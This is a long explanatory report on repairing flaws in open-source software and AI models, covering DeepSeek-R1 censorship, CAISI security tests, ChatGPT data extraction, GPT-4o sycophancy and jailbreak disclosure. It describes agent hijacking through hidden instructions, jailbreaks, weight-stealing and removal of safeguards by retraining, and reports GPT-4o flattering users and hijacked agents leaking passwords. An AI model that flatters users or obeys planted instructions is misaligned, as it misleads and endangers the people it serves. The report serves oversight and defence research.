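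Someone therefore has to read each repair before accepting it. Oliveira says GitHub is accountable for the quality of what it suggests, but its customers decide what goes into their code. He advises them to fix the riskiest flaws first and release repairs in groups, since an AI tool could otherwise produce 2,000 proposed changes overnight. A large company can assign more staff to this review, but in a volunteer project it falls to the same few maintainers who were reading the reports.

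### Who pays for the work

Companies that depend on open-source software have begun to spend more on repairing it. In March 2026 seven of them, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to help maintainers assess and repair reported flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. That is about three times what companies first pledged to the Core Infrastructure Initiative after Heartbleed. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic offers a further $35 million for open-source security, but as credits for using Claude. Maintainers can use credits to scan for more flaws and draft repairs, but not as income.

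By September, Infosecurity Magazine had described five new coalitions for securing open-source software. Anthropic supports two joint repair efforts, Akrites and Gold Eagle. The largest commitment is Project Lightwell, for which IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have promised $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source programs, has promised $50 million and 100 engineers, and wants to be a "maintainer of last resort" for projects that nobody else maintains. These are the companies' own figures from their May announcements, as reported in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026).

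Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat told TechTarget that with an open-source project there is often "no one you can call". A customer who has a flaw in a commercial product can at least demand a repair from its producer. But open-source licences let Red Hat or Chainguard make the repair when maintainers can't.

Hellekson estimates that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to install the patch for a critical vulnerability. Adding engineers upstream won't shorten that wait and may lengthen it if they produce patches faster than customers can test them.

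## DeepSeek-R1: repairing a model whose weights are published

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Users soon noticed that it refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and answered questions about Taiwan with stock statements of the Chinese government's position. About a month later the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had trained to answer such questions. Perplexity didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because DeepSeek's licence lets anyone modify and share R1. The repair worked in the version Perplexity tested, but for a time the company's own customers received another version in which much of the censorship had returned.

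### How weights differ from source code

R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at full precision. They contain no single faulty line to correct, and the weights that produce R1's refusals also contribute to its answers on other subjects.

R1's censorship depends on the language and the task as well as the subject, so it doesn't work like a list of banned words either. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models didn't consider unsafe. R1 gave a stock pro-government answer to 97% of them and refused the rest. It censored only 61% of the prompts when they were translated into Farsi. It also showed no sign of censorship when summarising and translating articles that had been deleted from the Chinese internet.

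Very little training data can produce such behaviour. Naseh and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores in maths and science hardly changed. It also began to censor its answers to other questions about China. Someone could have found the 30 examples by reading the training data, but would have had nothing comparable to look for with only the weights.

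DeepSeek has not published R1's training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's general description of the underlying model's training data as web pages and e-books. The company says some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models that it had not meant to include, so even DeepSeek knows only roughly what its model learned from.

An open-weight model is in some ways more like a binary than source code. People can run it, change it and share the result, but they don't have the material it was made from. They have more rights over the model than 0patch has over Windows, but about as little insight into why the original behaves as it does.

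### Ways to repair a model

Suppose a library runs R1 and wants it to answer questions about Taiwan fairly. The quickest repair is to add an instruction to every request, asking the model to describe the competing positions. This takes minutes, but the model may not follow the instruction. The library could also add a filter, a separate program that checks questions or answers and blocks some of them. A filter can block a bad answer but can't supply a better one, so it is more useful against dangerous answers than against censorship.

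Further training changes the model itself, using thousands of example questions with good answers. Direct editing changes selected weights by calculation instead, for instance to correct one outdated fact. It is more precise in principle, but its side effects are hard to predict. The most thorough repair is to retrain the model from scratch on different data.

| Repair | Published weights | Withheld weights |
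|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Anyone who runs a copy | Producer for everyone, customers for their own use |
| Filters | Anyone who runs a copy | Producer for everyone, customers for their own use |
| Further training | Anyone with enough computing power | Producer, and customers if it sells this as a service |
| Direct editing | Anyone with the expertise | Producer |
| Retraining from the beginning | Producer, unless it also publishes the data and code | Producer |

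Publishing the weights therefore makes the most difference in the third and fourth rows. However, "anyone" in the third row is too broad. Perplexity could afford further training of a model as large as R1, but Naseh and colleagues note that a university could not.

### Perplexity's repair

Perplexity first identified about 300 subjects that R1 censored. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, it then used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and assembled 40,000 prompts in several languages from consenting users. It also needed good answers to train on, but The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company didn't disclose where those came from, so outsiders can't check them for errors or for Perplexity's own bias.

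Perplexity tested the modified model on more than 1,000 further examples, using human annotators and AI judges to assess how often it evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. The company's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the model as fully "uncensored" and reports that it did as well as the original in maths and reasoning.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) checked the claim differently, with a program they wrote to search for forbidden subjects automatically, because a fixed set of questions can reveal only the refusals somebody thought to test for. The program tries six requests for each candidate subject and counts the subject as forbidden if at least half of them fail. On Tulu 3, whose training data is public, it found about five in six of the subjects the developers had trained the model to refuse.

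They ran this search on two copies of a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The full-precision copy stores each weight in 16 bits. The other was quantized, meaning its weights were rounded to 8 bits to make it smaller and cheaper to run. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive subjects, including human rights and the status of Taiwan, while the full-precision copy refused none of them. One plausible explanation is that Perplexity's training changed the weights only slightly, so rounding cancelled part of the change.

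Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals on Perplexity's own service, and one of the company's engineers confirmed that the service ran a copy rounded to 8 bits, although Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision one. Its paying customers had reason to think that the flaw was gone, like the TETRA radio users who had installed ETSI's ineffective fix. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, less than two months after the release.

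Perplexity could correct its own service, but not the copies that other people had made. The model card lists 12 quantized versions of R1 1776. Some of them may have lost the repair too, and the only way to find out is to test each one.

Naseh and colleagues' results for R1 1776 were better. They sent all 10,030 of their prompts to Perplexity's service, and the model censored none. They published in May, so they may have run the test after the fix. For 600 of the prompts, they also compared the accuracy of R1 1776's answers with that of answers they had got from the original R1 by working around its censorship. One AI judge found the original more accurate in 58% of cases and another in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

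With 600 prompts, chance would very rarely produce either result. But both judges were OpenAI models, which may have rated R1's style more highly, and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's repair with their own method. Perplexity's training may well have made the model less accurate on the subjects the training was meant to get it to discuss. Most users would still have been better off, because the realistic alternative was R1's usual answer, not the one the researchers extracted.

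The two teams disagree about DeepSeek's own 70-billion-weight model. Rager and colleagues found that it refused to discuss a wide range of Chinese political subjects, while Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of its answers. The teams asked different questions and may have run different copies. If Naseh and colleagues are right, the smaller R1 1776 had little censorship to remove, and Rager and colleagues' comparison of its two copies is a poor guide to the full-size model. Rager and colleagues' observations of Perplexity's service would still hold.

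### What outsiders learned by running R1 themselves

Users could tell that R1 avoided certain questions without having its weights, but the weights helped people work out where the censorship was. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's own service answered some prompts with an error message, "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter outside the model. Someone who downloads R1 avoids that filter but still gets any censorship in the weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on China differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, except when R1 ran on Amazon's cloud service. Amazon's copy of the model, its instructions or its filters could explain the exception, and a customer who can only send questions can't easily tell which.

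On 30 September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a broader test comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using the company's service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

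Two of the tests concerned security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for a user, such as an email. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords. In jailbreaking, the user words a request to get around the model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

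CAISI wasn't neutral. The Trump administration had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the announcement to declare that American AI "dominates". But a slanted choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain gaps as wide as 94% against 8%, and anyone can download the same three DeepSeek models and test them again, though not on CAISI's private benchmarks.

The figures are for the weights as a user would run them at home. DeepSeek's service may block some requests that the model alone would accept. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a newer Chinese open-weight model, CAISI warns that tests of the producers' services might give different results, especially for security. In that assessment's safeguard tests, the American models had their producers' filters switched on and the Chinese models had none. The tests fairly represent what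 each user gets, but they don't compare the models alone.

CAISI also took account of rounding in that assessment by running an 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2, because the producer seemed to serve that version to its own users. It checked that the copy matched the producer's published scores in maths and science. Those scores might not reveal a change like the one Rager and colleagues found, since a model can solve equations just as well while refusing more questions about Taiwan.

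### Did DeepSeek change anything?

DeepSeek updated R1 after the public complaints of early 2025, but the new version, R1-0528, was more censored. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, calls it the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. R1-0528 was also the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the September report. DeepSeek presumably regarded weak security as a defect and censorship as a requirement, so only outsiders had a reason to remove the censorship.

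Censorship varied considerably between DeepSeek models. V3, the general-purpose model that preceded R1, censored 13% of Naseh and colleagues' prompts. They had selected those prompts because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the difference between the two models, but V3 evidently discussed much that R1 censored. V3.1 repeated Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to Ticong.

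All of these models came out before CAISI's September 2025 report, so none can be a response to it. DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, could be, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, covers only the model's abilities and cost. The GLM-5.2 assessment two months later included V4 in its security tests and judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models. That comparison gives little evidence of whether V4 improved on R1-0528. Finding out would require running the same tests on both models, which is possible because both sets of weights are public.

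The original R1 remains as it was, whatever DeepSeek did in later models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), published a year after R1 1776, tested R1 on ten questions about Taiwan, and R1 failed all ten in both Chinese and English. Users of R1 benefit from Perplexity's repair only if they know about it and switch to R1 1776.

### Does the comparison with open source hold?

This was disputed well before R1. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that the repair benefits of open source only partly carry over to published weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its producer can't recall or update their copies, and users can remove its safeguards. Defenders of open weights, including Kapoor and colleagues in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), stressed that outsiders can study such models and repair them independently.

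R1 is a good example for the defenders. Perplexity took about a month to repair a flaw that DeepSeek had no wish to repair. Two university teams then examined the repair, and one found a fault that Perplexity had missed. Some of this would have been possible without the weights, since Rager and colleagues also used their search on an Anthropic model whose weights are withheld. But most commercial services don't allow the kind of access the search requires, and no customer could have retrained R1 and published the result if DeepSeek had kept the weights.

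A producer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and the same is true of other downloaded software. Parcel's maintainers can't update the hospital's copy, and Log4j's maintainers couldn't update their users' copies. By contrast, when a producer runs the model for its users, as with ChatGPT, one correction reaches everyone at once. The same control lets the producer make the model worse for everyone at once. Naseh and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and counted only 13 clear refusals among their 10,030 prompts when they ran it themselves. The same model was much more heavily censored on Alibaba's website.

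Seger and colleagues' argument about safeguards is harder to answer, because it concerns a kind of flaw that ordinary software seldom has. A patch for Parcel protects whoever installs it, and a repair for agent hijacking would likewise protect the person running the model, who is the victim of the attack. That person will want the repair, so an outsider who trained R1 to resist hijacking could expect people to adopt the result. Such resistance is possible in a model with published weights. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, whose weights are also published, and none succeeded in hijacking it.

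A safeguard against misuse protects other people from the person running the model. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to install an improved safeguard and can keep using an old copy. With his own copy of the weights, he can also disable the new safeguard altogether instead of looking for a weakness in it. Publishing the weights lets many people improve the safeguard, but the improved version restrains only those who choose to run it. CAISI measured only what people could achieve against GLM-5.2's refusals by rewording their requests, so it treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

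## ChatGPT: flaws outsiders found through queries alone

Unlike R1, ChatGPT runs only on machines that OpenAI controls, so nobody can keep using an old copy after a repair. Outsiders have found flaws in OpenAI's models just by sending them requests, and in three well-documented cases OpenAI then changed its service. In one of these cases, OpenAI began withdrawing a faulty model four days after starting to release it. But outsiders could neither write the repairs nor check whether OpenAI had removed a flaw or only blocked the requests that revealed it.

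### Three flaws and their dates

| Flaw | Found | Reported | Repaired | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT repeated its training data | 11 July 2023 | 30 August 2023 | by 28 November 2023 | 28 November 2023 |
| Outsiders could reconstruct part of a model's weights | October 2023 | December 2023 | Google shortly before OpenAI, OpenAI on 3 March 2024 | March 2024 |
| An update to GPT-4o flattered users | 24–27 April 2025 | in public, on the same days | 27–29 April 2025 | OpenAI's full account, 2 May 2025 |

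Language models memorise some passages from their training data. ChatGPT rarely seemed to repeat any, and in ordinary tests it appeared about 50 times as private as earlier models. In July 2023 a researcher noticed that an unusual kind of request made it stop responding normally and print unrelated text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, searched nine terabytes of web material for passages that matched this text word for word. They recovered more than 10,000 memorised examples for about $200. Some of the text included real people's contact details.

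Several other people noticed the same odd behaviour in early August, but didn't realise that the text came from the training data. Nasr and colleagues hadn't realised it at first either. Torvalds's remark that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it applies here too. The team had the advantage of having tested nine open models with public training data, so they could check exactly how much of the output was memorised (0.2% to 1.4%). ChatGPT's training data was secret, so they had to compare its output with public web text instead, and probably missed some of what it had memorised.

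The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August and published their findings 90 days later. OpenAI hasn't given a date for its repair, but when the news site 404 Media tried the request after publication, ChatGPT refused it.

The second flaw threatened producers' secrets more than users' safety. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out a model's last layer, the final set of weights it uses to choose the next word, from a very large number of its answers. They recovered this layer from two of OpenAI's older models for less than $20. For GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, they measured only the layer's width and estimated that recovering the rest would cost between $2,000 and $8,000. They saw no immediate practical use for the layer, which is a small part of a model.

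*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers' web summary of their paper of the same name, dates the basic idea to 2020, but the researchers didn't realize until October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They notified the companies in December. Google changed its service first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, about when a 90-day deadline would have expired. Meanwhile, another team had independently found the same weakness.

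Carlini and colleagues had contacts that most outsiders lack. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind or at universities, and one worked at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them permission beforehand, confirmed that their measurements were right, and asked them not to publish the width of GPT-3.5's layer. A researcher without such contacts might have made the same measurements but couldn't have been sure they were correct.

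Users needed no special skill to notice the third flaw. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used. The new version praised users excessively, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, and by Sunday it could tell from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Raymond's claim about eyeballs fits this case well, although none of the users could see the code or the weights. The claim is a poor fit for the memorised data, because someone who sees a stray paragraph has no particular reason to suspect that it came from the training data.

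### Repairing everyone's copy at once

OpenAI first tried to correct the flattery late on Sunday by changing the standing instructions it adds to every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything. Parcel's hospital, by contrast, installed a patch 71 days after its release.

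Central repair also gives attackers less information about a fix. They can only send more requests and see what has changed, whereas with Firefox they can read the public patch, and with Windows they can compare the old and new binaries.

In April, OpenAI repaired the flattery quickly in large part because an update had introduced it, and the company could go back to the previous version. Memorised training data is in the weights, and earlier versions of ChatGPT had presumably memorised text too. Removing that text might require training a new model, so blocking a request known to extract it is much easier.

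A fix to a company's own service may not reach everyone who uses its model. When The Decoder tested the first attack after the paper came out, OpenAI's service no longer produced stray text, but a copy of GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service still did. The reporter couldn't verify that any of this text was training data. A company that licenses its model to others may therefore have to wait for them to update their copies, much as Linux's developers wait for device manufacturers.

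Customers can't refuse a central repair, even if it removes something they use. To stop the second attack, OpenAI and Google restricted a combination of optional settings in their services. Carlini and colleagues note that developers had legitimate uses for these settings. They also found that the attack still worked without the combination, but cost about ten times as much. Anthropic had never offered one of the settings and was never vulnerable.

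### What queries can't show

Users could show that GPT-4o flattered them, but they could not show why. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for the kinds of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery, though it called this an early assessment. To test that explanation, an outsider would need to retrain the model with one change at a time.

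OpenAI also revealed that some of its expert testers had thought before release that the model seemed slightly off. It released the model anyway because the automated tests looked good and a small group of users had liked the new version. None of its release tests measured flattery. These details could help others avoid a similar mistake, but outsiders know them only because OpenAI published them. The programmer Willison (2025) had criticised the company's first statement as "relatively thin" and was pleased with the fuller one.

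It is even harder to tell from outside whether a repair has removed the cause of a flaw. According to SecurityWeek, Nasr and colleagues thought OpenAI had blocked their particular request but left the underlying problems in place. The model still contained memorised text, and a different request might make it print some. Blocking one request resembles what Guilfanov did when he disabled one Windows command, but he published his patch, so anyone could see exactly what it blocked.

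Sending more queries can't rule out that a model will reveal memorised text. If an outsider sends 1,000 requests of one kind and none produces memorised text, he can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such requests would, but he learns nothing about other kinds of request. ChatGPT had looked safe in ordinary tests until Nasr and colleagues found a request that made it repeat training data 150 times as often as usual. With internal access, they could have tested the model as it was before OpenAI trained it to act as an assistant. Researchers were still studying the general problem in January 2026, when *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues) examined how much copyrighted text outsiders could recover from commercial models.

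A producer can even make a test give the wrong answer. Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence that makes a model's last layer look wider than it is. When they tried it on an open model with a width of 768, the width appeared to be 1,024. The defence is meant to mislead attackers, but it would mislead honest researchers just as well.

Models also change while people are studying them. By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o in about a year, and it admitted that it hadn't properly announced the April one. Outsiders can't test the April version now that OpenAI has withdrawn it, whereas anyone can still download the original R1. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) includes continued access to an unchanging model among the things researchers need. It also mentions the difficulty of telling a model's own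 refusals from a filter's, a problem that also arose with Amazon's copy of R1.

### Terms of use and lost accounts

A researcher looking for flaws in a commercial model usually has to make it do things that its producer forbids. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this work, including jailbreaks. A company could close the researcher's account or sue. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image service Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. When an artist showed that Midjourney's model reproduced copyrighted images, the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Replacing accounts cost him hundreds of dollars.

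Longpre and colleagues drew partly on informal talks with people who had chosen to do such research, so they can't say how many others the rules had put off. They observed that much of the research focused on OpenAI's models, because so many people depended on them, and on Meta's Llama models, because researchers could download the weights and had no account to lose. If this pattern is typical, publishing a model's weights draws researchers to it, and producers who withhold them get less outside testing unless their models are very popular.

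Someone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. The same weakness often affects several companies' models, because they work in similar ways. The flaw that Nasr and colleagues found seemed specific to one model, but Carlini and colleagues had to notify several services. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, since each has its own forms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre write that many people instead post jailbreaks on social media, where attackers can read them before any company has acted.

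Even a serious report may get no reply. In October 2025 the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of dangerous request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response, he and Adam Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026). They suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, because a written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it.

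### Protection for researchers

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises, which they called safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. Under the technical one, it would try not to suspend these testers' accounts, and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. Both would cover testing for any behaviour the company's rules forbid in its models, so researchers could study hate speech or dangerous advice as well as conventional security flaws.

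One objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise would protect only people who had followed the disclosure policy, which a court could judge afterwards. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder, because a company has to decide whether to suspend someone while the suspicious requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profit organisations vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, but concede that companies might accept only a few partners or exclude critical ones.

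A company's promise not to sue doesn't stop prosecutors from bringing charges. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research, as CyberScoop notes. It is less clear whether this policy covers someone who tests a chatbot for flattery or political bias.

OpenAI responded first, extending its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, though its wording left the limits unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that protected outside evaluators comprehensively. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that manages vulnerability reports for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of organisations that adopt it.

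### A common way to report flaws

Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe a second proposal, by 34 authors. According to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, some of the 34 had helped find the flaw that made ChatGPT repeat its training data. Under the proposal, researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and gives the time of the test. For bad answers, the report should also state how often they occur, because while one malformed file that crashes Parcel proves that Parcel has a flaw, a model may answer the same question well 99 times and badly once.

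Under the proposal, a new coordination centre would send each report to all affected companies and set a publication date, much as CERT/CC does for ordinary software. AI companies would also accept reports about safety and reliability, since many of their existing programmes covered only security.

Zhu and colleagues released a working version of the reporting system, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. A user answers at least six questions, and the system prepares one report that can go to several developers, CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. *FLARE-AI* (2026), the accompanying paper, surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that people often didn't know where to send a report and that recipients rarely passed it on.

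Making reports easier to send could produce the same overload that open-source maintainers face. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI testing company, raised this concern in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) and added that a credible organisation would have to back the scheme. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would give this role to NIST, requiring it to write reporting standards and maintain a central database.

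### What companies accepted in 2026

By August 2026 the largest companies had adopted only parts of these proposals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared how five of them handled jailbreak reports. Both find and report jailbreaks, and Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers, so they know the process well but have an interest in changing it.

| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Main limits |
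|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reward programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Similar reward programme for the same weapons | The same |
| Anthropic | Separate programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks | No payment; researchers agree a publication date with Anthropic |
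| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside its products | No way to explain the method, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | None in its vulnerability programme | Jailbreaks are outside its scope |

Anthropic's programme for reporting cyberattack risks comes closest to coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement and can tell other affected companies about it. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over a jailbreak, days after the model's launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that Anthropic treats cyberattacks more openly than weapons because of outside pressure more than the severity of the danger.

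The confidentiality agreements affect repair as well as publicity. Anthropic's weapons programme forbids researchers to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings. Nasr and colleagues could publish after 90 days and warn that the underlying flaw was probably still there. A researcher bound by one of these agreements can't set such a deadline, and may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Secrecy is easier to justify for chemical weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a compromise that would keep the dangerous details secret and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company has had time to fix the flaw.

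Google argues that jailbreaks don't suit a disclosure programme because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a company can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The case of the memorised training data suggests both are partly right, since OpenAI blocked the known request within 90 days but probably left the deeper problem unsolved. Google would still need to know how a jailbreak works to block it or fix the underlying problem, and a user can't explain that by pressing the thumbs-down button.

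## Audits with access to the internals of withheld models

OpenAI could explain why GPT-4o had flattered people because it had the training records, which its users lacked. A producer can show such records, or a model's internals, to chosen auditors without publishing them. In 2025 and 2026, auditors with this kind of access found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards that ordinary users would have had great difficulty finding, and in one case they also tested the repairs. But the producer usually decided what the auditors could examine and publish, and only the producer could change the model.

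### Between queries and published weights

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call query access "black-box" and full access to a model's workings "white-box", with intermediate levels between them. They treat access to training data, code and company records separately, because someone can have a model's weights and know almost nothing about its development, as R1's users do. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers to find out which kinds of access they needed.

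| Access | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities | How close the model came to an answer it didn't give |
| Permission to retrain | Whether a dangerous ability remains behind the refusals |
| Internal activity | Whether the model picks up on something that its answers don't show |
| Weights | All of the above, on a copy that the producer can't alter or withdraw |
| Training data | Where a flaw came from |
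| Company records | What the producer tested, knew and decided |

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text and then picks one. Suppose a model nearly always refuses a dangerous request but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its reply with "Certainly". An auditor with only query access would have to repeat the request about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. An auditor who can read the probabilities needs to make the request only once to find that 1 in 10,000 chance. He can also calculate how likely the model is to reproduce a private letter, without waiting for the letter to appear in its output as Nasr and colleagues had to.

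Retraining a model tests how firmly its safeguards hold. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which further training on a few harmful examples removed almost all of a model's refusals. An auditor allowed to do this learns what a thief, or a customer with the producer's permission to retrain the model, could get out of it.

Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With queries, the auditor can compare the model's answers to self-declared conservatives and liberals, but different questions might give a different result. With internal access, the auditor can train a small program to predict the user's politics from the numbers inside the model as it runs. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to them. This is better evidence than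 any number of answers that show no pandering, though the program may have missed information that was there.

An auditor with the weights can also calculate which change to a request would push the model furthest towards a bad answer, while someone with only query access has to guess. Outsiders developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are withheld, by making such calculations on an open-weight model and then using the resulting attacks on the withheld models.

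None of this shows where a flaw came from. An auditor needs the training data to find that out, as with the 30 censored answers that Naseh and colleagues planted. Bucknall and Trager also recommend giving researchers "model families", sets of models that differ in one respect, such as whether they have had a particular stage of training. An outsider could have used such a set to test OpenAI's explanation of the flattery.

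### How much the extra access helps

Google told the EU in 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Their case for access to internals is stronger for image models, where attacks calculated from the internals clearly beat guesswork, than for language models. They concede that people writing requests by hand still produce some of the best attacks on language models. Several of them worked for Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models and would benefit from more access.

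Bucknall and Trager found that much of the research measuring what models can do required only queries, preferably to a version retrained for the purpose. Researchers who study how models work needed the internals, but those interviewed disagreed about how soon such work would produce reliable tests. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get suitable access to the most capable models, an effect of limited access that is harder to see in published papers.

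*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least query access, because the system's answers show how it behaves in practice. Someone who studied only R1's weights, for example, would never have found the filter on DeepSeek's own service. A thorough audit needs both query access and internal access, because they reveal different things.

Auditors also need time. A team that has four days to set up its tools will gain little from permission to study a model's internal activity. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

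### Government institutes and ChatGPT

In July 2025 CAISI, a US institute, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could use them to control the computers the agent had access to in that session, and to impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. CAISI's team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking and got an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day after CAISI reported them, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

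Few of the repairs described so far were as quick, but the date comes from OpenAI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirms that the work led to security improvements and refers readers to the companies for details. Internal access also probably had little to do with the speed of the repair. Early access to the product helped CAISI understand how the system fitted together, but CAISI attacked the version OpenAI had released. The flaws were partly ordinary software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI could correct them on its own machines. CAISI's clearest advantage over other outsiders was that OpenAI's engineers were expecting its reports, whereas Barton-Cooper's warning to xAI got an automated reply.

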